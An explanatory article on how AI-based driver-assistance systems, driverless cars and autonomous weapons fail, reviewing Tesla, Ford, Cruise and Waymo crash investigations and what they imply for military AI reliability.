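# Reliability failures of AI in safety-critical roles, from driver assistance to weapons

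## What counts as a reliable machine when lives depend on it?

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill people. Railway signals, aircraft controls and reactor shutdown systems are old examples. Newer ones are cars that steer and brake themselves, with or without a person at the wheel, and weapons that find and follow targets and in some cases fire without human intervention. These newer systems sense their surroundings, work out what is there and act on it. Much of their software is called artificial intelligence (AI), and the cars and weapons share a good deal of it, especially the programs that recognise objects in images and radar returns.

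Mary Cummings (2026), an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* that the record of self-driving cars should inform what armies allow, because cars fail on public roads while weapons fail mostly out of sight. Any such comparison first needs shared definitions, because regulators, engineers and soldiers use words like "autonomous", "reliable" and even "failure" differently.

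### One decision, from sensor to action

A car is travelling at 40 miles per hour at dusk when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. In the first stage, sensing, cameras, radar and, on some cars, lidar (a laser range-finder) turn light and echoes into numbers. A low sun can wash out a camera image, and Cummings points out that lidar cannot measure the depth of water on a flooded road. In the next stage, recognition, software selects a patch of this data and labels it "pedestrian", usually with a score for how well the patch fits the label. The software may mislabel a shadow as a pedestrian or fail to label the real one.

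Prediction estimates the pedestrian's path over the next few seconds. People stop, turn back and drop things, so a forecast that she will keep walking at a steady pace will sometimes be wrong, even though the system labelled her correctly. Planning then chooses whether to brake, steer or do both, and action carries out that choice through the brakes and wheels. Ice or a worn tyre can make a sound plan fail at this stage. The chain repeats many times a second, and errors pass from one stage to the next, so even a well-designed planner will not brake for a pedestrian missing from the data it receives.

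SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the car industry's standard vocabulary, uses the term "dynamic driving task" for the same activities: steering, controlling speed, detecting and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. The term excludes choosing a destination.

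An air-defence battery, a group of launchers tied to a radar and a control post, runs through a similar sequence. The radar picks up echoes, and software joins successive echoes into a track, the path of one object. Recognition means working out what the object is. Its speed, height and course give clues, and so does the coded radio reply that friendly aircraft send when a ground station queries them. Prediction means calculating where an interceptor could meet the object and where the object will hit if nothing stops it. Planning means ranking the threats and deciding when to launch. The interceptor then flies, often steering itself over the last stretch. CNAS, a Washington think tank, (2021) lists much the same functions and gives the military names "detect-to-engage" sequence and kill chain for the whole process.

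Each stage here can also fail in its own way. Interference can produce a track where there is no object. A friendly pilot's transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code, and the missing reply then counts as evidence of an enemy. Two objects flying close together may swap tracks, so that the interceptor chases the wrong one. Some causes of failure lie outside the chain. When the Pentagon set its policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012, it listed several, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, including human error, coding errors, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks.

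When something goes wrong, a driverless car can usually fall back on what SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, if possible out of the traffic. An air-defence battery under attack has no safe default when it is unsure what it is tracking, because holding fire is right if the track is an airliner but may be fatal if it is a missile.

### Rules, examples and who is in charge

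Engineers can build most of these stages in either of two ways. In a rule-based system, they write the conditions themselves, such as classifying an object as a missile if it descends faster than a set speed and sends no friendly code. In a learned system, they collect examples, such as street images with the pedestrians marked, and a training procedure adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs match the marks. The resulting rule is encoded in the weights, so engineers can't simply read it. Real products often mix the two approaches. According to Cummings, the vast majority of AI in today's weapons is rule-based, but large efforts are under way to add neural networks, which self-driving cars already rely on.

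For cars, the main distinction is between driver assistance and driverless operation. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines both by SAE's numbered levels in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Driver assistance, Level 2, can steer and control speed at the same time in some circumstances, but the driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". A Level 3 system drives by itself but may require the driver to take over. A driverless car, Level 4, does all the driving within certain limits and needs nobody on board ready to take over. Driverless cars still involve humans. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings objects that every such car now on the road has remote operators.

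Makers design a car's automated driving system for certain places, weather, speeds and situations, and engineers call these limits its operational design domain. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a public guide, gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather.

SAE International assigns roles by how a system is designed, not by what people actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. A passing lapse that comes from the inherent design limits of a Level 2 feature does not count as a "system failure", presumably because the driver is there to cover it. So a driver-assistance system can miss an obstacle, and the car can hit it, without any system failure in SAE's sense. This definition would be useless as a measure of reliability, though it is a defensible way to divide work between driver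 and machine.

US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. Since 2023, it has counted a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The full definition, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that operators can override but that can attack without their input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An air-defence battery could be either type, depending on whether its crew must approve each launch or can only stop one. The Department of Defense's 2012 policy already allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but not to select humans as targets.

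Official definitions don't fully settle which weapons count as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drones of the US company Anduril, which can run a whole mission by themselves but whose operators reportedly make the final call on each attack. The same drone is autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its operators' orders. The official wording may also change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews.

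### False detections and missed detections

A false detection occurs when a system reports an object or threat that is not there, and a missed detection occurs when it fails to report one that is. In a car, a false detection can cause phantom braking, where the car brakes hard for nothing and the driver behind may run into it. In an air-defense battery, a false detection can lead to an interceptor being fired at a friendly aircraft, and a missed detection can let a missile through.

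The two errors are linked because a detector produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold score at which the machine reacts. Suppose that scores for empty stretches of road follow a bell curve centered on 0 and scores for pedestrians follow one centered on 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Because the curves overlap, raising the threshold spares the car's occupants some false alarms but leaves more pedestrians undetected.

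| Threshold | Empty scenes reported as pedestrians | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

Changing the threshold cannot lower both error rates at once. To do that, engineers have to move the curves further apart, with a better sensor, better training or several looks at the same object. If pedestrians scored 4 on average, a threshold of 2 would make both error rates 2.3%. Extra looks take time, though, and a car at 40 miles per hour covers about 18 metres every second.

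Choosing the detection threshold requires a judgement about harm. A carmaker that gets many complaints about phantom braking can reduce them by raising the threshold, but its cars will then miss more pedestrians. The rate of one error therefore means little without the rate of the other, since a detector that reports an obstacle everywhere never misses one.

### What a percentage leaves out

Reliability is the probability that a system performs correctly over a stated period in stated conditions. A reliability figure that omits the period or the conditions has no clear meaning.

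The meaning of "99.9% reliable" depends on what is counted. If it refers to camera frames, and the camera takes ten a second, an error occurs every 100 seconds on average, though most errors may be harmless because the next frame corrects them. If it refers to miles, and failures are independent, the chance of driving 1,000 miles without one is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If it refers to engagements by an air-defence battery, the battery may never fire often enough in its service life for anyone to check the figure.

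Operating conditions matter as much. A fleet of cars might handle 99.9% of junctions correctly in dry daylight and 90% on rainy nights. If it meets one junction in a hundred on a rainy night and the rest in dry daylight, it will score 99.8% overall. If the same cars, running the same software, move to a place where they meet half their junctions on rainy nights, the score will fall to about 95%. Learned systems face a further hazard because the new place may differ from anything in their training data, a mismatch engineers call distribution shift.

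Official language is often looser than this. The 2023 US directive, as reproduced in Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires a weapon to have demonstrated its reliability "under realistic conditions". The clause doesn't specify a probability or a period, and "realistic" can cover a test on a quiet desert range or one with many decoys in the air.

### Repeatable and predictable

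Neural networks do not always give different outputs for the same input, and in practice a system can be deterministic or predictable without being both. One common account of why learned systems are unreliable gets these points wrong. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Cummings contrasts rule-based systems, which give the same output for the same input, with neural networks, whose outputs she says will differ on every run even when the input does not. Her 2026 paper goes on to treat "completely predictable" and "completely deterministic" as the same thing.

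A trained classifier with fixed weights labels images by arithmetic, so the same image will normally get the same label each time. Outputs can vary for other reasons. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually draw each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates, though their operators can switch this sampling off. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding in the last digits and occasionally changes the result in a borderline case. Sensor noise makes two photographs of one street taken a moment apart different inputs to the network. Cummings's description fits the example she uses in the Physics Today interview, a language model that gets the same question twice, but not the object detector in a car.

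That detector is still unpredictable, because nobody can say in advance which inputs it will get wrong. A one-megapixel colour image contains three million numbers, which can combine in far more ways than any test programme could cover. The weights don't contain a readable list of the inputs it gets wrong either. Two pictures that look identical to a person can get different labels, even though each picture gets the same label every time. Rule-based programs can also surprise their makers, when rules that work well individually interact in a way nobody tested.

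Replaying one recorded scene through a deterministic detector 1,000 times gives the same result every time, so the repeats add no evidence about its reliability. Driving the scene again does add evidence, because the light, the distance and the sensor noise all change a little. Cummings and her colleagues ran cars with driver assistance at an inflatable dummy on a test track, at 40 miles per hour, a couple of hundred times. She told Physics Today that one system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. A law that required weapons to be deterministic would also achieve less than it seems to. A supplier could go a long way towards meeting it by switching off random sampling, and the weapon would then make the same mistake whenever it received the same input.

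### Why the evidence comes from the road

In the United States, NHTSA orders carmakers and operators to report crashes involving driver-assistance and automated driving systems. A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. For driverless cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away, and many lesser crashes must be included in monthly reports. NHTSA makes most of this information public. Companies that report late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

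The crash data are incomplete. Companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, the crash narrative and whether the car was within its operating conditions. Without that last item, nobody can work out reliability in stated conditions. Crash reports also omit the miles the fleet drove without crashing.

Armies publish far less. Cummings writes that they are not open to sharing performance problems, and the secrecy extends to doctrine. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says that the Pentagon approved new targeting principles in April 2026 without disclosing them, and that the latest public version dates from 2018. Armies have good reason for some of this secrecy, since an enemy who learns where a detector fails will exploit it. But even if every army published its records, there would still be less evidence about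 weapons than about cars. Cars drive millions of miles among witnesses, police officers and insurers, while an air-defense battery may wait years between real engagements, and the wreckage often lands where investigators can't reach it.

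## How have driver-assistance systems failed?

Two US agencies produce most of the public evidence on failures of driver assistance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes and determines their probable cause. It can recommend changes but does not assign blame, and by law, its reports cannot be used in civil suits for damages. NHTSA, the regulator that collects the crash reports, looks for defects across all cars of a given type. Its Office of Defects Investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation, may upgrade that to an engineering analysis, and can then seek a recall. NHTSA uses the term "alleged defect" until it reaches a conclusion, which it has not yet done in several of the cases below.

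A crash report is weaker evidence than a finding by either agency. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three US crashes in which one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems was listed as engaged. Autopilot, the older one, mainly holds the car's speed and lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles junctions and city streets, but despite its name it is a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise. The filings establish only that a system was on, not that it caused the crash. The same records could include a Tesla hit from behind by a lorry while waiting at a red light.

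### Obstacles the car did not brake for

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot holding it at 74 mph, 9 mph above the limit. A lorry coming the other way turned left across its path. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and travelled about 910 feet further. The driver died. The afternoon was clear and dry, and a witness told investigators that nothing blocked the view between the two vehicles. Habib recorded in *Investigation PE 16-007*, NHTSA's inquiry into the crash, that the driver also did nothing to avoid the lorry.

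The NTSB put the crash down to the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had let him disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. For example, Tesla's manual said the steering feature was for highways with access only by ramps, but the software did not enforce this limit. Side roads join US-27A, where he died, which is how a lorry came to be turning across it. The software nevertheless classed the road as a "preferred roadway" and would have let him set a speed of up to 90 mph.

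The board also found that Autopilot had "functioned as designed" although its "operational limitations played a role", according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot ‘functioned as designed’ but ‘played a role’*. Both findings can be true because SAE International's definitions make the driver responsible for handling a Level 2 system's design limits, and Autopilot was not designed to handle lorries crossing the road reliably.

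Nearly three years later, a Tesla Model 3 using partial automation collided with another lorry at a junction in Delray Beach, Florida, and one person died (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, 2020). Two crashes are not enough to calculate a failure rate, but the second makes it harder to treat the Williston crash as a freak event.

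Ford has had a similar problem to Tesla's. Its BlueCruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, though they must keep watching the road. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry after two Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia, killing three people in total. In January 2025, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a closer investigation covering about 129,000 cars. The upgrade was not a finding that BlueCruise had a defect.

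Driver-assistance systems that rely on radar have long had difficulty with stationary objects. Bridges, signs and guardrails all return radar echoes, and a car that braked for each of them would be impossible to drive. Engineers have often dealt with this by making the software discount stationary echoes at high speed, but it then risks discounting a stopped car in the lane as well. This could explain the two Ford crashes, but so could a camera's failure to detect an unlit vehicle in the dark. The basic facts of the crashes are not enough to determine which happened.

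### Steering into a barrier

On 23 March 2018, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on steered out of its lane and into a concrete barrier, whereas the Williston car had stayed in its lane. The Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101, in the second lane from the left, towards an exit ramp that splits off to the left. It moved left into the gore, a paved wedge between the ramp and the main lanes that is closed to traffic, and struck the end of the barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died of his injuries.

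The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* lists Autopilot first in the probable cause, finding that it steered the car into the gore "due to system limitations". A gore has a painted line on either side, much as a lane does, which may be why software that steers by such lines could follow it. The driver did not respond, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. The board faulted Autopilot more directly here than in the Williston crash, where it listed the system's design only as a contributing factor.

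The driver's injuries also had a cause unrelated to software, a wrecked crash attenuator, which is a crushable cushion that highway engineers put in front of barriers like this one. An earlier crash had wrecked it, the California Highway Patrol had not reported the damage, and the state's transport department was generally slow to make such repairs. With a working cushion, the same steering error might have hurt him less. Death counts therefore depend on the condition of the road as well as the performance of the car, and a study of software reliability would have to count the steering error even if he had not been seriously hurt.

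### Degraded cameras and late warnings

NHTSA opened an inquiry into FSD on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3.2 million cars. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and listed six more recent incidents that might be related.

Any camera loses detail in glare, fog or dust. The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect this loss and to warn the driver appropriately. The camera still delivers an image, and the obstacle detector still scores it for obstacles. If glare has washed out the car ahead, that part of the image may look much like empty road and get an equally low score. The score alone can't then distinguish a clear road from a hidden car, so a separate program has to assess the quality of the image.

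Tesla introduced what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. Radar had offered a partial check on the cameras, since sun glare does not affect it and fog affects it much less. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres a second, so an alert that late is of little use even to a driver who is watching. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

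Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had the cars been running it. Even then, it might not have prevented those three, and it apparently would not have affected the other six. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

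On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon counting", a way of processing the camera signal, which it said eliminates the loss of performance in glare. In a letter dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the tests behind this claim and asked whether a list of promotional statements was accurate. One was the claim by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he wrote in reply to a post complaining that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

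In the letter, NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks is relevant to what the company understood about the limits of using cameras alone. It also wants to know why, in 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wrote that the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate drivers may have been unaware that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for stepping in. These are the agency's suspicions, and the colour change might have had a good reason, such as drivers ignoring an alarm that went off too often.

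Tesla did not immediately comment when NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have ordered a recall or closed the case since then.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2.9 million Teslas, focused on traffic violations rather than poor visibility. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Of these reports, 44 were complaints to the agency, which are allegations, and the other 14 reports came from the companies' crash reports and the media.

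In six reported crashes, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes injured someone. In at least some of the incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red. Failure to see the light is a poor explanation for those cases, because something had made the car stop. The car may have misread the signal later, mistaken another lane's signal for its own, or recognised the red light correctly but planned badly. Some drivers complained that the car's screen showed the wrong signal, which suggests a recognition error in at least their cases.

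Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which NHTSA took as a sign that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there. Repeated failures in one place affect estimates of reliability because they are not independent. If the software mishandles some feature of a junction, every car running that version may fail there repeatedly, even if the fleet's average across all junctions is still excellent. Fixing the problem at Joppa also doesn't show whether other junctions share that feature.

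The other common complaint is that cars use the wrong lane. NHTSA counted 22 reports of FSD entering opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossing a double yellow line, or trying to turn onto a road despite wrong-way signs. It also counted 11 reports of the car going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a through lane. Some complaints describe more than one fault, so the groups overlap.

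At about the same time, six FSD users told NBC News that they had had trouble at railway crossings, and four supplied videos, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). NHTSA told NBC that it had raised the matter with Tesla, and it included crossings in its definition of the alleged defect in a letter to the company on 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then, complaints to the agency had risen from 44 to 62. The inquiry had been widely reported, so the increase does not show that the cars were getting worse.

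Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. NHTSA agrees that the driver remains fully responsible, but it is examining whether FSD sometimes does something so unexpected that the driver has no chance to supervise it. It asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

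Tesla released an update to FSD the week the inquiry became public but did not immediately comment on the inquiry (Carrier Management, 2025). NHTSA later extended the deadline for Tesla's answers to 23 February 2026. The inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, the lowest formal stage, and NHTSA had not found FSD defective at that point.

### Braking for nothing

Phantom braking results from a false detection, the opposite of the missed detection at Williston. On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into phantom braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites 354 complaints received over nine months. The number had reached 758 by 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla to request data.

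NHTSA announced on 2 July 2026 that it had closed its inquiry into unexpected braking in Teslas, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). By then, the agency had received 1,182 complaints itself and counted about 25,900 incidents in total after removing duplicates from Tesla's records, or roughly 37 per thousand cars. According to the closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically complained that their car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed. That ranges from mild braking (10 mph over three seconds) to nearly the hardest a car can brake on dry tarmac (20 mph in one second). Many of the drivers were on fast roads in sunshine, with shadows across the surface.

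NHTSA closed the case because it found "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It had identified no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, drivers typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a crash. Reports had also fallen after Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

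The lack of collisions is the strongest of these reasons. The fall in reports is harder to interpret, because NHTSA noted that complaints had risen around a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage. Complaints may have fallen partly because publicity faded or owners got used to the fault. The software changes may well have helped too, but complaint counts can't separate these effects.

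Cummings wants armies to learn from failures on the road. In the closed Tesla case, NHTSA did not reject the reports that cars had braked for no visible reason, and some of the data matched Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The case supports her concern about how often such software makes this error, but it is much weaker evidence of harm, because a driver could cancel the braking by pressing a pedal and the agency found no crash. A false detection in an air-defence battery could do far more harm because the battery controls weapons, but the Tesla complaints don't show how often a battery would make that error.

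Reducing false detections can increase missed detections. In its visibility inquiry, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every FSD change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. It also asked Tesla to describe the method behind each change, such as adjusting a threshold or adding training data, and any effect on missed detections. The letter making these requests was dated 2 July, the day NHTSA announced the end of the phantom-braking case.

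## How have driverless cars failed, and are they still safer than people?

A Tesla driver can cancel phantom braking by pressing the accelerator, but in a driverless car only the software or a remote assistant can catch a mistake in time.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 736 American crashes of cars with Level 4 automation between July 2021 and December 2024, some of them with a test driver on board. Cars from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, were in 488 of these crashes, and cars from Cruise, which was a subsidiary of General Motors, were in 141.

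### Hit from behind

Cummings attributes 50% of the 2023 crashes of self-driving cars in California to possible false detections, 33% to unexpected actions by others, 10% to missed detections and 7% to planning mistakes, in which the car perceives the scene correctly but does the wrong thing. She says developers had anticipated only the last two causes, and that the first two emerged once the cars were driving among the public. This is one reason she wants weapons to be tested physically as well as in simulation.

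The 50% figure counts crashes in which another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind. The same happens in about 30% of crashes involving human drivers, and Cummings takes the difference as a sign of phantom braking, in which a car brakes for something that isn't there. The figure therefore doesn't show that half of all crashes began with phantom braking.

Both phantom braking and correct braking would produce rear-end crashes. A driver following too closely may hit a car that stops hard for a real child, and a driver who expects the car ahead to go through an amber light may hit it when it stops. Careful driving of this kind could raise the share of rear-end crashes even if the detector makes no errors.

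The share can also rise simply because other crashes become rarer. Teoh and colleagues' figures for crashes serious enough to report to the police show this happening with Waymo:

| | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind, as a share of all crashes | 20% | 11% |
| Hit from behind, per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| All crashes, per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human drivers, but these crashes make up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's total as of the human total. The 40% figure is based on only 13 crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase, so the true rate may be no lower than the human one. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Needless braking could be one reason why the reduction in being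 hit from behind was so much smaller, so the 40% figure doesn't rule out faults in the cars' detectors.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked for signs of abrupt braking in federal crash reports from several companies. The driverless car was stationary on impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for cars driven by people. Jang concludes that there is no sign in the data that an abrupt driving style was causing the cars to be hit. This is a weak test, because a car that brakes suddenly is often still moving when the driver behind hits it, so phantom braking could lower the stationary share. The paper is also a single-author preprint.

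The 50% is best read as the maximum share of the crashes that could have come from needless braking followed by a rear-end impact. To find the actual share, investigators would need to know what each car's software had detected when it braked. The companies hold the logs that would show this, and Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the crash narratives in the federal database.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

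Cummings's example of the second group, unexpected actions by others, is also the best-documented failure of a driverless car. At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting in adjacent lanes at a red light in San Francisco. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed what happened next from the reports of an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned.

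The Cruise car and the Nissan pulled away when the light turned green. A pedestrian then stepped onto the crossing at the far side of the junction, against her signal. She spent 2.6 seconds in the Cruise car's lane, while the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned system predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California's rules tell drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. By then, the Cruise car's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking.

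About two seconds later she came off the Nissan and into the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. If the car had started braking then, it would have missed her. Instead it sped up slightly. Its software had lost track of her after the first impact and now recognised her only intermittently, so it eventually braked for an unidentified object in the road. It issued the brake command a quarter of a second before contact and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it struck her at 18.6 mph. The left front wheel then ran over her.

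The car stopped with the woman underneath it. The car's body had partly hidden her from the lidar, and the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. A camera on the left of the car had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

The car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then pulled towards the kerb to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. It stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against her legs, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

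Cummings's account of the crash differs from this one in important ways. She writes that the car predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead and sped up towards it. In Koopman's timeline, the car predicted 7.7 seconds before impact that the pedestrian would cross its lane, but it first predicted an imminent collision only 0.41 seconds before impact. Cummings also says that the car "forgot" the woman because computer vision has no memory. But the car had tracked her for more than half a minute, so its software could carry information from one moment to the next. It lacked an adequate way to keep track of a person who disappeared from view right beside it, a narrower fault that engineers can probably do more about. Her main point still holds, because the car did not foresee trouble that might have made a cautious driver slow down.

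The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure. Each part worked roughly as designed, but the design did not cover what happened. The investigators accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence may have been far-fetched, but people do get knocked into the next lane. A rule against moving until a remote helper had looked would have prevented the dragging, even without better tracking.

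The woman survived but spent almost a year in hospital. Cruise did not volunteer to regulators that its car had dragged her, and one regulator then suspended the company's operations. Cruise stopped running cars without drivers that month and later cut 24% of its workforce.

### A school-bus fix that may not have worked

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a bus stopped this way, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, then told the agency that it had recorded 19 such violations since the start of the school year. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still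 in the road when it drove past the bus. Atlanta's schools counted six.

The cars had generally recognised the buses. They stopped, or began to stop, and then moved off too early. According to the company's recall papers, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. While waiting, the software could determine that the car was in the bus's way and drive on to clear it, breaking a law that protects children. Cummings therefore classes the case as a planning mistake.

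Waymo said it had updated the affected cars by 17 November 2025, and in December it filed a recall of 3,067 of them. The recall consisted of the software update, so the cars stayed on the road. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed the updates had made the cars better than human drivers at this task.

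The Austin district, however, recorded a 20th violation after the stated fix, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district counted at least five violations after an update that Waymo had said would solve the problem. The two counts may start from different updates. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined, Wilkins reports in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*.

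In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether a recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later violations. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

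Waymo's reply may well mean that a later software change worked. But it doesn't show that the violations have stopped, because a car is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches it, and schools were closed for the summer for part of that time. The reply also suggests that citations continued until about March, some four months after the cars had supposedly become better than people at stopping for buses. A remote helper's mistake contributed to at least one violation. The NTSB is running a separate investigation. Waymo said in December 2025 that nobody had been injured.

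### Closed lanes, hand signals and flooded roads

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. One covered cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving in them, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The previous week, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. It was still working on the remedy when it filed the recall.

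The other recall concerned junctions where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The Cruise car also failed after losing sight of a person who was still there, but Waymo has published little about the cause of its collision, so the resemblance may be superficial. Waymo finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

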